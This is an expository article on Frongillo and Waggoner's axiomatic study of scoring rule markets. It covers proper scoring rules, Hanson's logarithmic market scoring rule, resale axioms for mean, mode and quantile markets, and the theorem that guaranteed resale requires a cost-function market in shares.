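# Frongillo and Waggoner's axiomatic study of scoring rule markets

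## How a scoring rule becomes a market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoffs depend on a future event, such as an election or next month's rainfall. Organizers set up these markets to get a forecast. Traders stake money on their beliefs, and the final price summarizes those beliefs. When there are few traders, a buyer may wait a long time for a seller, so many of these markets have an operator, usually a computer program, that takes the other side of every trade.

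In some market designs, the operator calculates every payment from a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. In *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets*, Frongillo and Waggoner (2018) asked in what sense such a mechanism is a market. A designer can build one for a median or a most likely outcome as easily as for a probability, but traders may be unable to sell back what they bought. Frongillo and Waggoner wrote down axioms that a market might satisfy and checked which kinds of forecast are compatible with them. Their main theorem is that, with finitely many outcomes, almost the only markets that guarantee resale are those that trade shares to predict expected values.

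### Contracts, scores and properties

In their paper, a contract is a list of a trader's net payoffs, one for each possible outcome, after subtracting whatever the trader paid. For example, a ticket worth 1 if it rains, bought for 0.30, is a contract with a payoff of +0.70 if it rains and −0.30 otherwise. Traders care only about their expected payoff, so they are risk-neutral and indifferent to when the money changes hands.

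A scoring rule S(r, y) is a payment that depends on a forecaster's report r and the outcome y. It is proper if the expected payment is highest when the forecaster reports what they believe. The standard example is the logarithmic rule, which uses natural logarithms. A forecaster who gives an event probability r receives log r if it happens and log(1 − r) if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 expects −0.500 from reporting 0.8, −0.526 from reporting 0.7 and −0.545 from reporting 0.9, so understating and overstating the probability both lower the expected payment.

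Often nobody needs the whole probability distribution, only a statistic of it such as the mean, the median or the mode. Frongillo and Waggoner call such a statistic a property and write Γ(p) for its correct value, or values, under the belief p. A scoring rule elicits Γ if, for every belief p under consideration,

Γ(p) = argmax over r of E_p S(r, Y),

which means that the correct reports are exactly those with the highest expected score. The rule −(r − y)² elicits the mean and −|r − y| elicits the median. One tidying condition, non-redundancy, excludes any report that is correct only under beliefs for which some other report is correct as well.

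To illustrate the condition, suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, which is r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event has probability 0.6 expects a score of 0.4 + 0.2r, so they report 1. The rule elicits which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely, but not their probability. Reports strictly between 0 and 1 are redundant because they are optimal only when the forecaster's belief is exactly one half, and 0 and 1 are also optimal then.

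No scoring rule elicits the variance. If an outcome Y is either 0 or 1, a forecaster certain of 0 and a forecaster certain of 1 both hold beliefs with zero variance, so a rule that elicited the variance would have to score the report "zero" above every other report whichever outcome occurred. "Zero" would then also have the highest expected score for a forecaster who thinks the two outcomes equally likely, but the variance of that belief is 1/4. More generally, if two beliefs give an elicitable property the same value, any mixture of them must give it that value too, and mixing usually raises the variance. A designer can instead ask for the means of Y and Y² and compute the variance from them.

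### Hanson's chain of payments

A scoring rule handles one forecaster. Ten forecasters cost ten scores, and at the end the sponsor holds ten different numbers. A betting market produces a single number, but only if several people turn up to bet on the same event. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, combined the two. The operator keeps one public report, which anyone may replace, and whoever replaces it receives the new report's score and pays the old one's:

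payment = S(new, y) − S(old, y).

A trader cannot control the old score, so the best single move is to maximise the expected new score by reporting honestly. Someone who agrees with the current report loses nothing by leaving it alone.

Suppose the operator opens at 0.5 under the logarithmic rule and three traders move the report to 0.8, then 0.4, then 0.9. If the event happens, they receive +0.470, −0.693 and +0.811, so the operator pays a total of 0.588, which is log 0.9 − log 0.5. If it does not happen, they receive −0.916, +1.099 and −1.792, and the operator gains 1.609. Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so in either case the operator's total payment depends only on the opening and last reports. As Hanson points out, a sponsor minimises the expected payment by opening the market at their own belief.

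The reports in this chain need not be probabilities. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008), in *Eliciting properties of probability distributions*, extended it to any property that a scoring rule elicits. In a median market, for example, a trader who moves the current report from r to r′ receives |r − y| − |r′ − y|, where y is the outcome. Frongillo and Waggoner call the whole family scoring rule markets. They write that a decade after the extension, researchers knew practically nothing about these markets beyond which properties are elicitable, except when the property is an expected value.

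### The same market in shares

For expected values, the mechanism can also be described in a way that looks more like trade. The operator sells shares that pay 1 if the event happens, tracks the number q of shares sold, and charges C(q′) − C(q) to anyone who moves that number from q to q′. The cost function C is convex, so each further share costs more than the last. For Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the best-known market of this kind, the cost function for a single event is C(q) = log(1 + e^q). The price per share for a very small purchase is the slope of C, which is e^q / (1 + e^q).

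| Shares sold, q | C(q) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

Buying one share at q = 0 costs C(1) − C(0) = 1.313 − 0.693 = 0.620 and moves the price from 0.500 to 0.731. The trader gains 0.380 if the event happens and loses 0.620 if it does not. Changing a report from 0.500 to 0.731 under the logarithmic score has the same payoffs, log 0.731 − log 0.500 = +0.380 if the event happens and log 0.269 − log 0.500 = −0.620 if it does not. The payoffs match exactly for every trade because a price of p = e^q / (1 + e^q) makes log p equal to q − C(q) and log(1 − p) equal to −C(q).

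In the market, a trader reports honestly by buying shares until the price equals their belief. A trader who believes the event has probability 0.8 expects to make 0.180 by buying one share and 0.166 by buying two. Buying 1.386 shares gives the highest expected profit, 0.193, and brings the price to exactly 0.8.

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, proved the equivalence for probabilities over any finite set of outcomes. Under mild smoothness conditions, strictly proper scoring rules and convex cost functions correspond one to one, and the two corresponding markets give a trader the same profit for the same price movement as long as all prices stay positive. The cost function C(q) is the largest value of p·q − G(p) over all p, where G(p) is the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects under the corresponding scoring rule.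 In the one-event LMSR, G(p) is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), so C(q) is log(1 + e^q).

A constant b sets the scale in C(q) = b log(1 + e^(q/b)). With b = 10, a share bought at even odds costs 0.512 and moves the price only to 0.525, but the most the operator can lose rises from 0.693 at b = 1 to 6.93. With N outcomes and a uniform start, the maximum loss is b log N. Hanson preferred the logarithm for a different reason. A bet on A given B leaves the probability of B unchanged, and with three or more outcomes no other rule has that property.

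### Two axioms that single out the family

Suppose a designer can offer any menu of contracts at any moment, and the menu can depend on everything that has happened so far. Let F(r, y | h) be the net payoff, at outcome y, to a trader who reports r after the history h of earlier reports. Frongillo and Waggoner (2017) state two conditions on F in the longer version of *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets*.

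A market is incentive compatible for a property Γ if, for every history h and every belief p, the reports that maximize a trader's expected payoff are exactly those in Γ(p). Formally, Γ(p) = argmax over r of E_p F(r, Y | h), where F(r, Y | h) is the trader's payoff for reporting r after history h when the outcome is Y.

Path independence means that, for every history h, all reports r and r′, and every outcome y, F(r, y | h) = F(r′, y | h) + F(r, y | h, r′).

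Incentive compatibility means that a trader's best single trade moves the market to the value they believe. Path independence means that a trader earns the same by moving the market to r through r′ as by moving it there directly, so nobody gains by posting a misleading report and then correcting it. An operator who pays every forecaster a proper score with nothing subtracted satisfies the first condition but violates the second, since a forecaster could collect more by repeating the same report whenever the score is positive.

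A mechanism satisfies both conditions if and only if it is a scoring rule market whose rule elicits Γ (Theorem 4 of the published paper).

One direction has a short proof. Let a be the standing report in a scoring rule market. The expected payoff of reporting r is E_p S(r, Y) − E_p S(a, Y). The second term does not depend on r, so the maximisers are exactly the values in Γ(p). The market is also path independent, because moving from a to r through r′ pays [S(r′, y) − S(a, y)] + [S(r, y) − S(r′, y)], which equals S(r, y) − S(a, y), the payment for moving directly to r.

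For the converse, take any F that satisfies both conditions and define S(r, y) as F(r, y | ∅), the payoff for reporting r when there is no history. We can prove by induction on the length of the history that after any non-empty history with last report a, the payoff for reporting r is S(r, y) − S(a, y).

If a is the only earlier report, path independence from the empty history gives F(r, y | ∅) = F(a, y | ∅) + F(r, y | a). Writing S(r, y) for F(r, y | ∅), we get F(r, y | a) = S(r, y) − S(a, y).

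For a longer history, let a be the last report, h the history before a, and b the last report in h. Path independence gives F(r, y | h, a) = F(r, y | h) − F(a, y | h). By the induction hypothesis, the right-hand side is [S(r, y) − S(b, y)] − [S(a, y) − S(b, y)], which equals S(r, y) − S(a, y). Incentive compatibility at the empty history then implies that S elicits Γ.

By this argument, every payment is a difference of scores except the first, which is S(r, y) because there is no earlier score to subtract. If the operator's opening report counts as the first entry in the history, every trader's payment is such a difference, and the mechanism is exactly Hanson's chain.

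Frongillo and Waggoner describe the proof as very close to earlier work on markets for means. Its novelty is that it holds for any property. They also regard incentive compatibility as a weak requirement, since nearly every scoring rule elicits something. Even the crude rule elicited the more likely outcome. Most of the restriction comes from path independence.

### No sure profit

Earlier work on share markets assumed the absence of arbitrage and used that assumption to derive the cost function. In a scoring rule market, the absence of arbitrage follows from non-redundancy. By Proposition 5, no trade has a payoff that exceeds some fixed positive amount at every outcome. Suppose one did, and it moved the report from r to r′. Then S(r′, y) > S(r, y) for every y, so r′ would have a higher expected score than r under every belief. The report r would therefore never be correct, and non-redundancy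 rules out such reports.

The proposition covers one trade against the standing report. Someone who trades twice, with other people trading in between, can end up with a sure gain. For example, suppose a trader in the LMSR buys one share for 0.620, another trader buys the next one for 0.814, and the first trader then sells their share back for 0.814. The first trader makes 0.194 whatever the outcome, because the other trader moved the price. The chance of such gains is why people who can trade again may not want to report honestly in their first trade.

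### Traders who return, bluff or manipulate

Betting markets have a good forecasting record. Hanson cites the Iowa Electronic Markets, which were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. The two axioms do not explain that record. Incentive compatibility concerns one trader who maximises the payoff of one trade, and neither axiom implies that the final report combines what different people know.

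Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the event happens only if both coins land heads. An LMSR opens at 0.25. Ann trades, then Bob, then Ann again. Ann sees heads, so she believes the event has probability 0.5. If she posts 0.5, she expects to make 0.144, but Bob can then work out whether the event happens and move the report to the correct answer, so she can make nothing on her second turn. If she instead stays quiet and Bob infers nothing from her silence, he moves the report to 0.5 when his coin shows heads. Ann then knows both coins landed heads and moves the report to 1, which earns her 0.693. Bob has heads half the time, so she expects to make 0.347 by staying quiet.

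How common this is depends on how the traders' signals are related. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) reviews two earlier studies of the logarithmic rule. In 2007, Yiling Chen and colleagues found that honesty at every step is an equilibrium when the traders' signals are independent given the true value. They also gave an example without that independence in which one trader does better by misreporting. In 2008, Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami studied signals that are unconditionally independent, like the two coins, and found that with unlimited rounds of trading, honesty at every step is generically not an equilibrium.

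Ostrovsky asked whether the information comes out eventually anyway, and the answer depends on the security. A security is non-separable if, under some prior, every trader puts the same value on it whatever they have privately seen, although their pooled information would give a different value in at least one possible state. All other securities are separable. If a security is separable, its price converges in every equilibrium to its expected value given all the traders' information. If it is non-separable, this convergence fails for some prior and some equilibrium. Any security that pays in exactly one state of the world is separable, including Ann and Bob's, so with unlimited rounds Ann's silence can delay convergence but not prevent it.

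Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, give an example in which the price never moves. An analyst in Washington knows whether a candidate's result in the Iowa caucus will match the result of the general election, and a voter in Iowa knows who will win the caucus. Together they know who will be president, but if all four combinations are equally likely, each alone values a security on the presidency at 0.50 and has no reason to trade. Adding a security on the caucus would solve this, because the voter would trade it and the analyst would see its price and then trade on the presidency. Chen and colleagues also extend Ostrovsky's theorem to several securities and outline the proof. Equilibrium prices must converge, and if they converged to the wrong value of a separable security, some trader could make an arbitrarily large profit by deviating. They note that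 nobody has shown that such equilibria always exist. For traders who look only one trade ahead, separability is again necessary and sufficient for prices to reach the right value.

Offering a security for every state of the world always works, but a US presidential election has more than 2^50 such states. Even an organiser who cares about a single event may need almost half as many securities as there are states of the world to be safe against every pattern of private information. These results all concern probabilities and expected values, and they do not automatically carry over to a market for a median or a mode.

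Some traders want to move the forecast and do not mind losing money. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, model a trader who cares only about raising the final probability and who trades just before an honest trader. If the honest trader knows about the manipulator, the false report has no effect. If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator imitates someone with the most favourable signal possible. If the honest trader is partly suspicious, the manipulator randomises among the most favourable signals, because always claiming the best one could expose the manipulation. Huang and Shoham propose capping how far the report can move in one turn. In simulations, the honest traders usually finished revealing their information before the manipulator finished moving the report, and stopping the market at that point often gave a better forecast.

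Later work has found Ostrovsky's condition fragile. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that markets for separable securities can fail to pool information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The operator's uninformed opening price can then affect how much information the market reveals, and their experiment with prediction markets supported this. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, observe that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable. In their model, traders can buy more signals in every period. As the cost of a signal falls, markets for nearly all securities pool information, whatever the traders knew at the start.

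## The market axioms, tested on means, modes and medians

A trader who has just moved the report can undo the trade by moving it back, because path independence makes the two payments cancel. Once somebody else has traded, whether the first trader can still exit depends on the statistic the market is used to predict. Frongillo and Waggoner's axioms cover these exits, the operator's losses and traders with little money.

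### What the axioms require

Bounded worst-case loss means that there is a number B such that S(r, y) − S(r0, y) ≤ B for every report r and outcome y, where r0 is the opening report. The left-hand side is the operator's total loss if the market closes at r and the outcome is y, so the operator never has to set aside more than B.

For the neutralization axioms, write F(r′, y | r) for S(r′, y) − S(r, y), the payoff from moving the report from r to r′. The worst payoff of a contract is its lowest value over all outcomes. Trade neutralization means that for every risky trade from r1 to r1′, and every later market state r2, there is a report r2′ with

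F(r1′, y | r1) + F(r2′, y | r2) = c for every y,

where c is strictly greater than the worst payoff of the original trade. Ordinary markets work this way: the owner of a gold bar can nearly always sell it for something. So does the LMSR. If a trader buys one share at even odds for 0.620 and other traders then sell until the price is 0.047, the operator still pays 0.030 for the share, and the trader leaves with a sure loss of 0.590 instead of risking the full 0.620.

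The inequality has to be strict. A share that pays 1 or 0 has a worst payoff of 0, and an operator who offers 0 for it gives the holder no reason to sell, since keeping the share is at least as good whatever they believe. If equality were enough, almost any mechanism would satisfy the weakest of these axioms, because a trader can always do nothing.

Portfolio neutralization extends the requirement to any collection of contracts, which the trader must be able to sell in one trade. This matters to a trader who bought the same contract several times, with other people moving the report between purchases. Path independence does not help in that case because it covers only consecutive trades.

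Under weak neutralization, some further trade must raise the trader's worst payoff, but their total payoff may still depend on the outcome. Frongillo and Waggoner consider this close to full resale. If the operator agreed to swap any holding for its worst payoff in cash, a trader could first raise the worst payoff and then make the swap, and the operator would never lose by it.

The last axiom, bounded trader budget, requires that for every market state r, every belief p under which r is not a correct report, and every ε > 0, there is a trade that loses less than ε in the worst case and has a positive expected payoff under p. In a large market, most people can afford to risk only a tiny fraction of what the operator stakes, and this axiom ensures that they still have a reason to trade.

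### Means

The quadratic rule for the mean, −(r − y)², can be shortened to S(r, y) = 2ry − r², because the −y² term cancels out of every trade. Moving the report from r to r′ pays r² − r′² + 2(r′ − r)y.

Suppose a trader moves the report from 1 to 3. The payoff is 4y − 8, the same as buying four units of y at 2 each. If others then move the report to 10, the trader can move it to 8, which pays 36 − 4y, the same as selling four units at 9 each. The two trades together make a sure profit of 28.

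In general, the cancelling trade is a step of the same length in the opposite direction, starting from wherever the market now stands:

r2′ = r2 − (r1′ − r1).

Frongillo and Waggoner print this as r1 − r1′, omitting the current state r2. In the example, that formula would move the report from 10 to −2, which pays 96 − 24y and leaves the trader with 88 − 20y. With the corrected formula, the trader's total is 2(r1′ − r1)(r2 − r1′) whatever the value of y. If the report had fallen to −10 instead of rising to 10, the trader could have left with a sure loss of 52, whereas keeping 4y − 8 would risk an unlimited loss. Portfolios are no harder to sell, since any number of trades adds up to a constant plus a multiple of y.

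But if y can be any real number, every trade in this market, however small, can gain or lose an unlimited amount. The operator's loss has no bound, and nobody with a limited budget can trade. By Proposition 7, a market for an expected value can have bounded loss only if the possible values lie in a bounded range. In that case, any scoring rule keeps the loss bounded if an honest forecaster's expected score G is bounded. For example, if y lies between 0 and 1 and the quadratic market opens at 0.5, the operator can lose at most 0.25.

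By Proposition 8, a bounded range also lets traders with small budgets participate, provided G is differentiable. Moving the report from 0.50 to 0.51 risks about 0.010, and a trader who believes the mean is 0.8 expects to gain about 0.006. If G had a kink at the current report, even the smallest move could risk at least a fixed amount.

The quadratic market does not keep its resale property on a bounded range, although Frongillo and Waggoner suggest informally that it does. Let y and all reports lie between 0 and 1, and suppose a trader moves the report from 0.2 to 0.8. The trader then holds a contract worth 1.2y − 0.6, which is −0.6 at worst. If the report later falls to 0.3, the trader would have to move it to −0.3 to cancel the contract, and that is outside the permitted range. Even if the operator accepted that report, the trader would be left with a certain −0.6, the same as the contract's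 worst payoff.

A different rule avoids the problem, since Theorem 9 shows that every expected value over finitely many outcomes has a market that satisfies portfolio neutralization, bounded loss and bounded trader budget together. This market uses the cost function C(q) = log Σ exp(q·φ(y)), where the sum runs over all outcomes y and φ(y) is what a share pays at y. The LMSR is a special case.

Suppose a share pays the number rolled on a die. The price opens at 3.50, and buying one share costs 4.66 and raises the price to 5.43. However many shares people buy or sell, the price stays strictly between 1 and 6, so a holder can always sell for more than 1, the least a share can pay. The operator's loss stays below log 6, or about 1.79.

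### Modes

In the simplest market for a mode, the score is 1 if the report matches the outcome and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four outcomes and a trader moves the report from 1 to 2. They gain 1 if the outcome is 2 and lose 1 if it is 1. Other people then move the report to 3. The table gives the trader's total payoff for each report they could make next.

| Next report | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 | Worst payoff |
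|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no trade) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A trader can avoid the loss at outcome 1 by reporting 1, though Frongillo and Waggoner write that no report avoids it. But that report creates an equal loss at outcome 3. The worst payoff remains −1 whatever the trader does, so their conclusion that the market fails even weak neutralization holds.

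It also excludes people with small budgets, because every trade risks exactly 1. An operator could divide all payments by 100, but then anyone could change the forecast by risking 0.01. Frongillo and Waggoner expect that the forecast would then jump from outcome to outcome without necessarily combining what people know.

Theorem 6 extends the result to every property with finitely many possible values, such as which of five ranges contains the median. Any market for such a property has bounded loss but fails trade neutralization and bounded trader budget. Finitely many reports allow only finitely many contracts, so if the number of outcomes is also finite, the largest payoff limits the operator's loss.

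To see why resale fails, suppose that a market with k possible reports satisfies trade neutralization, and take any risky contract d. From any report, a trader could make a trade that pays −d plus a constant, and could keep doing so from each new report. Within k such trades, the market must return to an earlier report. The payments around that loop must add up to zero, but they also add up to a multiple of −d plus a constant, which varies with the outcome. The market therefore cannot satisfy trade neutralization.

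Traders with small budgets can be shut out for a related reason. Every change of report risks a loss, because if the new report never scored worse than the old one, the old one would be redundant. There are only finitely many trades, so one of them has the smallest worst-case loss, and a trader who cannot afford that loss cannot take part.

### Medians and other quantiles

In the median market with S(r, y) = −|r − y|, a trader who moves the report from 0 to 2 gains 2 if y is at least 2 and loses 2 if y is 0 or less, with the payoff rising linearly in between. If other people then move the report to −3, the trader can move it up to −2 or down to −4, but either move lowers their total payoff at some outcomes.

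| Trader's position | y = −5 | y = −1 | y = 3 | Worst payoff over all y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trade, 0 to 2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| After a further step from −3 to −2 | −3 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| After a further step from −3 to −4 | −1 | −3 | +1 | −3 |

A trader who raises the report loses the full size of the change at every outcome at or below the current report, and a trader who lowers it loses the full size of the change at every outcome at or above the current report. If a trader's worst outcomes lie on both sides of the current report, any move therefore increases the loss on one side, so no trade can reduce the worst-case loss. Here the worst outcomes are all the values up to 0 and the current report is −3, so they lie on both sides of it.

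If other people had moved the report to 5 instead, all the worst outcomes would lie below it, and the trader could raise their worst payoff from −2 to 0 by moving the report down from 5 to 3. Mean markets on the real line don't have this difficulty because every payoff is a straight line in y. A trade's losses therefore all lie in one direction, and a move opposite to the original trade offsets them.

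By Theorem 10, the problem affects every scoring rule for the median or any other quantile. The α-quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability α. Under mild conditions, and apart from terms that cancel in a market, every scoring rule for it has the form

S(r, y) = (α − 1{y ≤ r})(g(r) − g(y)),

where g is strictly increasing and 1{y ≤ r} is 1 if y ≤ r and 0 otherwise. Changing α or g alters the size of the losses but not where they fall. For the 0.9-quantile with g(r) = r, a step up of length 1 costs 0.1 at outcomes below both reports, and a step down costs 0.9 at outcomes above both. The example above therefore works for every quantile: the trader moves the report up, and others then move it below where that trade began.

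Traders can still correct the forecast despite this failure. A trader who now believes the median is −4 expects to profit by moving the report there, but cannot reduce their worst-case loss.

Quantiles do better than means on the other axioms. By Theorem 11, every quantile has a market with bounded loss, even if the outcome can be any real number. For the median, the operator can use S(r, y) = −|g(r) − g(y)| with the sigmoid g(r) = e^r / (1 + e^r), which maps the real line to the interval between 0 and 1. Because g is increasing, it preserves the order of outcomes, so the median of g(Y) is g of the median and honest reporting remains optimal. If the market opens at 0, the operator loses less than 0.5.

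The bound leaves little reward for corrections in the tails. Correcting the report from 0 to 2 can earn up to 0.381, but correcting it from 10 to 12 only about 0.00004. An operator would need to centre and stretch the sigmoid to cover the values people think plausible.

Theorem 12 states that quantile markets satisfy bounded trader budget if no belief puts positive probability on any single value. In the ordinary median market, a step of length ε risks only ε, and it has a positive expected payoff if the trader believes that the outcome exceeds the new report with probability above one half. Frongillo and Waggoner's proof also assumes that g is continuous. The result needs this assumption because a step across a jump in g would risk at least a fixed amount, however small the step.

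| Statistic and setting | Bounded worst-case loss | Bounded trader budget | Trade and portfolio neutralization | Weak neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, any real outcome, quadratic rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected value, finitely many outcomes, suitable rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mode, finitely many outcomes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Median or other quantile, any real outcome, suitable rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |

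### What a small budget does to the forecast

The bounded trader budget axiom guarantees a profitable trade, and with two outcomes that trade moves the forecast straight towards the trader's belief. Fortnow and Sami (2012) proved in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* that, under mild smoothness conditions, no scoring rule always has this effect with three or more outcomes. They also proved that from any starting point inside the range, there is a budget at which a whole region of beliefs leads to the same report.

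The logarithmic rule illustrates both results. Suppose the market gives three candidates a probability of 1/3 each, and a trader can afford to lose at most log 2, or 0.693. They therefore cannot push any probability below 1/6. If they believe the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, their best report is 0.648, 0.185 and 0.167. The furthest point they can afford on the straight line from the market's probabilities to their belief is 0.595, 0.238 and 0.167. If they believe 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, their best report is 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167. It would be the same if they believed 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, so later traders cannot tell which candidate this trader considers second most likely, even if they know the trader's budget.

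Fortnow and Sami propose a mechanism in which traders deposit their budget and report it along with their belief. The forecast then moves straight towards the belief, and the operator's loss stays bounded. The mechanism guarantees only that nobody gains by splitting a trade, which is weaker than path independence.

### Bets on a continuous outcome

An organiser who wants a whole distribution over a number, not just its median, could let people bet on any interval. Gao and Chen, in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Continuous-Outcome Market Makers*, studied markets in which a share pays 1 if the outcome falls in the chosen interval. They proved that if the cost of a bet changes continuously with the width of the interval, the organiser cannot have both bounded loss and prices that always rise when people buy.

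In the proof, a trader knows the outcome and has a fixed budget m. To win s, they narrow an interval around the outcome until s shares in it cost no more than m. Their profit is at least s − m, and s can be as large as they like. A minimum interval width does not prevent this, because the trader can buy the interval below a point just above the outcome and the interval above a point just below it, then sell the whole range. This leaves a bet on the narrow overlap.

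Splitting the range into fixed intervals avoids the theorem, but the organiser must choose their width. Wide intervals stop people from expressing what they know, and narrow ones increase the organiser's maximum loss. With equal opening probabilities, the LMSR's maximum loss is 4.6 for 100 intervals and 9.2 for 10,000. Gao and Chen also consider splitting intervals as orders arrive and dividing the probability equally between the pieces. The loss is then at most M log 3 after M orders, but people have an incentive to bet on the widest of several equally priced intervals, whatever they believe. None of this contradicts Theorem 11, because a median market does not sell bets on intervals.

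### How forecasting platforms handle numbers

Kalshi and Polymarket trade yes/no contracts, according to the comparison site OddsReference. A numerical question can be split into several of these, one for each threshold or range. The data vendor Codex has a format for such contracts, *PredictionMarketThresholdBucket*, with fields for a quantity, such as a temperature or a film's box office takings, and for its bounds.

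The price of a yes/no contract estimates a probability, which is an expected value, so an operator could run each contract as an LMSR with guaranteed resale. Readers can still infer a median from the prices. If "above 2" trades at 0.80, "above 3" at 0.55 and "above 4" at 0.30, the median lies between 3 and 4. But the operator must choose the thresholds beforehand and faces the same trade-off as with fixed intervals.

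The forecasting site Metaculus has collected whole distributions since it introduced them in *Me-calculus* (2016). Forecasters build each distribution from weighted bell curves, and their scores depend on the logarithm of the density they gave to the actual value. According to the *Scores FAQ*, the site keeps densities between 0.01 and about 35, so two forecasters' log scores for a value within the range can differ by at most about 8.2. Without an upper limit, someone who knew the answer could earn an unlimited score, much like the trader in Gao and Chen's proof. Metaculus is not a prediction market, according to its *FAQ*. Forecasters do not buy out the previous report, so they have nothing to resell.

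Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has tried several designs for numerical markets. In an early version, described in its *New market types*, people entered a bell curve and the software divided the range into 100 buckets. A Manifold user (2024) complained that the site had repeatedly released and removed numerical markets. Manifold's documentation lists questions about a number within a range among its market types.

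Metaculus publishes a median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In a forum post, *Metaculus and medians*, a reader objected that the published median of about 248,000 monkeypox infections in 2022 was at least four to seven times too low as a headline figure. The mean of a skewed quantity can be far above its median. It is 7.4 times the median if the logarithm of the number of infections is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Someone budgeting for vaccines may need the mean. Because infections are whole numbers, an organiser who caps the count can use Theorem 9 to run a market for the mean with guaranteed resale and bounded loss.

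## Why guaranteed resale requires a market in shares

A trader in a mode or median market may be unable to cancel their position with a later trade, whereas a trader in an LMSR market always can. Theorem 16, Frongillo and Waggoner's main result, explains the difference. If there are finitely many outcomes, an operator can guarantee resale only by selling shares at prices that come from a convex cost function. The market can then predict only the expected payoffs of those shares, or a coarser version of them.

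### The exact statement

The theorem concerns a slightly wider class than ordinary cost-function markets. The operator sells k securities, and φ(y) lists what one share of each pays at outcome y. A vector q records how many shares of each the operator has sold. A trade from q to q′ pays

(q′ − q)·φ(y) − [C(q′) − C(q)],

where C is convex. In an ordinary cost-function market, traders may buy any real number of shares. In a generalized one, they may buy only bundles from a set Q, the share space, which might contain only whole numbers of shares.

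With finitely many outcomes, a scoring rule market satisfies trade neutralization if and only if it is a generalized cost-function market that meets two conditions:

1. Q is an additive group. If v and w are permitted bundles, so are −v and v + w.
2. The market is quasi-open. For every state q in Q, every nonzero bundle v in Q and every price vector x at q, x·v < max over y of v·φ(y).

A price vector at q is a subgradient of C, a vector x with C(q′) ≥ C(q) + x·(q′ − q) for every q′. If C is smooth at q, the only subgradient is the gradient. Quasi-openness therefore means the price of a permitted bundle is always below the most the bundle can pay. Since −v is permitted whenever v is, the price is also always above the least the bundle can pay.

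A market is open if C is smooth and its price vectors are exactly the expected payoffs under beliefs that give every outcome a positive probability. The LMSR is open because its prices approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. Quasi-openness is weaker because it restricts only the prices of bundles that people may trade.

The theorem also shows that trade neutralization implies portfolio neutralization. An operator who guarantees resale of each individual contract therefore also guarantees resale of any collection of contracts in one trade.

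### From cancelling trades to shares

The proof begins by subtracting from each contract its average payoff over the outcomes. This removes the contract's cash component, which carries no risk. For example, one LMSR share bought at even odds pays +0.380 or −0.620. The average is −0.120, and subtracting it leaves +0.5 or −0.5. A share bought at any other price leaves the same amounts.

Let h(r) be the list of scores for report r, one for each outcome, after subtracting their average. Let D be the set of differences h(r′) − h(r) over all pairs of reports. D contains every trade the market can offer, with any fixed cash payment removed. Under trade neutralization, D is closed under negation and addition, and every contract in D is available from every market state (Lemma 13).

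Negation is easy, because the trade from r′ back to r has the opposite payoffs. For the rest, suppose a trader moves the report from a to b and the market later stands at c. Trade neutralization guarantees a report e with

h(b) − h(a) + h(e) − h(c) = 0,

so h(c) + h(a) − h(b) is in H. Since a, b and c can be any reports, a trader at any state c can obtain any contract d in D, because h(c) + d is always in H. Now take two contracts in D, d = h(r′) − h(r) and d′. Since h(r′) + d′ is in H, its difference from h(r), which is d + d′, is in D.

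The mode market with four outcomes fails this test. Moving the report from 1 to 2 pays −1 at outcome 1 and +1 at outcome 2, but no single trade pays −2 and +2 at those outcomes.

The next step is to choose the securities. Pick contracts d₁, …, d_k from D such that every contract in D is a combination of them in exactly one way. With n outcomes, k is at most n − 1, because the payoffs of a cashless contract add up to zero. These k contracts are the securities φ, and each contract in D corresponds to a bundle of shares in them. The bundles that occur make up Q, which is a group because D is. Moving the market from its opening report to r therefore pays

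v(r)·φ(y) + g(r),

where v(r) is a bundle of shares and g(r) is an amount of cash.

Each bundle in Q corresponds to exactly one report. At least one report provides it because, by Lemma 13, every contract is available from the opening state. If two reports provided the same bundle, their payoffs would differ only by a fixed amount of cash. Either one report would pay less at every outcome and so never be correct, or the two would be duplicates. Non-redundancy excludes both cases.

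To recover the cost function, let G(x) be the highest expected payoff open to a trader who expects the securities to pay x. This is the largest value of v(r)·x + g(r) over all reports r. Then define

C(q) = the largest value of q·x − G(x) over all expected payoffs x.

C is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of q. It also gives the price the market charges for the bundle v(r), which is −g(r). The definition of G implies that v(r)·x − G(x) ≤ −g(r) for every x. The two sides are equal if r is a best report for someone who expects x, and non-redundancy guarantees that such an x exists. Hence C(v(r)) = −g(r).

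Trade neutralization also requires the price of any permitted bundle v to be below M, the most that v can pay, at every state. Suppose the price were at least M at some state q. A trader sells v at q, and other people then bring the market back to q. To cancel the position, the trader has to buy v, which by convexity costs at least M. But M is also the most that the trader could owe by waiting, so buying v back does not improve their worst payoff, and trade neutralization fails.

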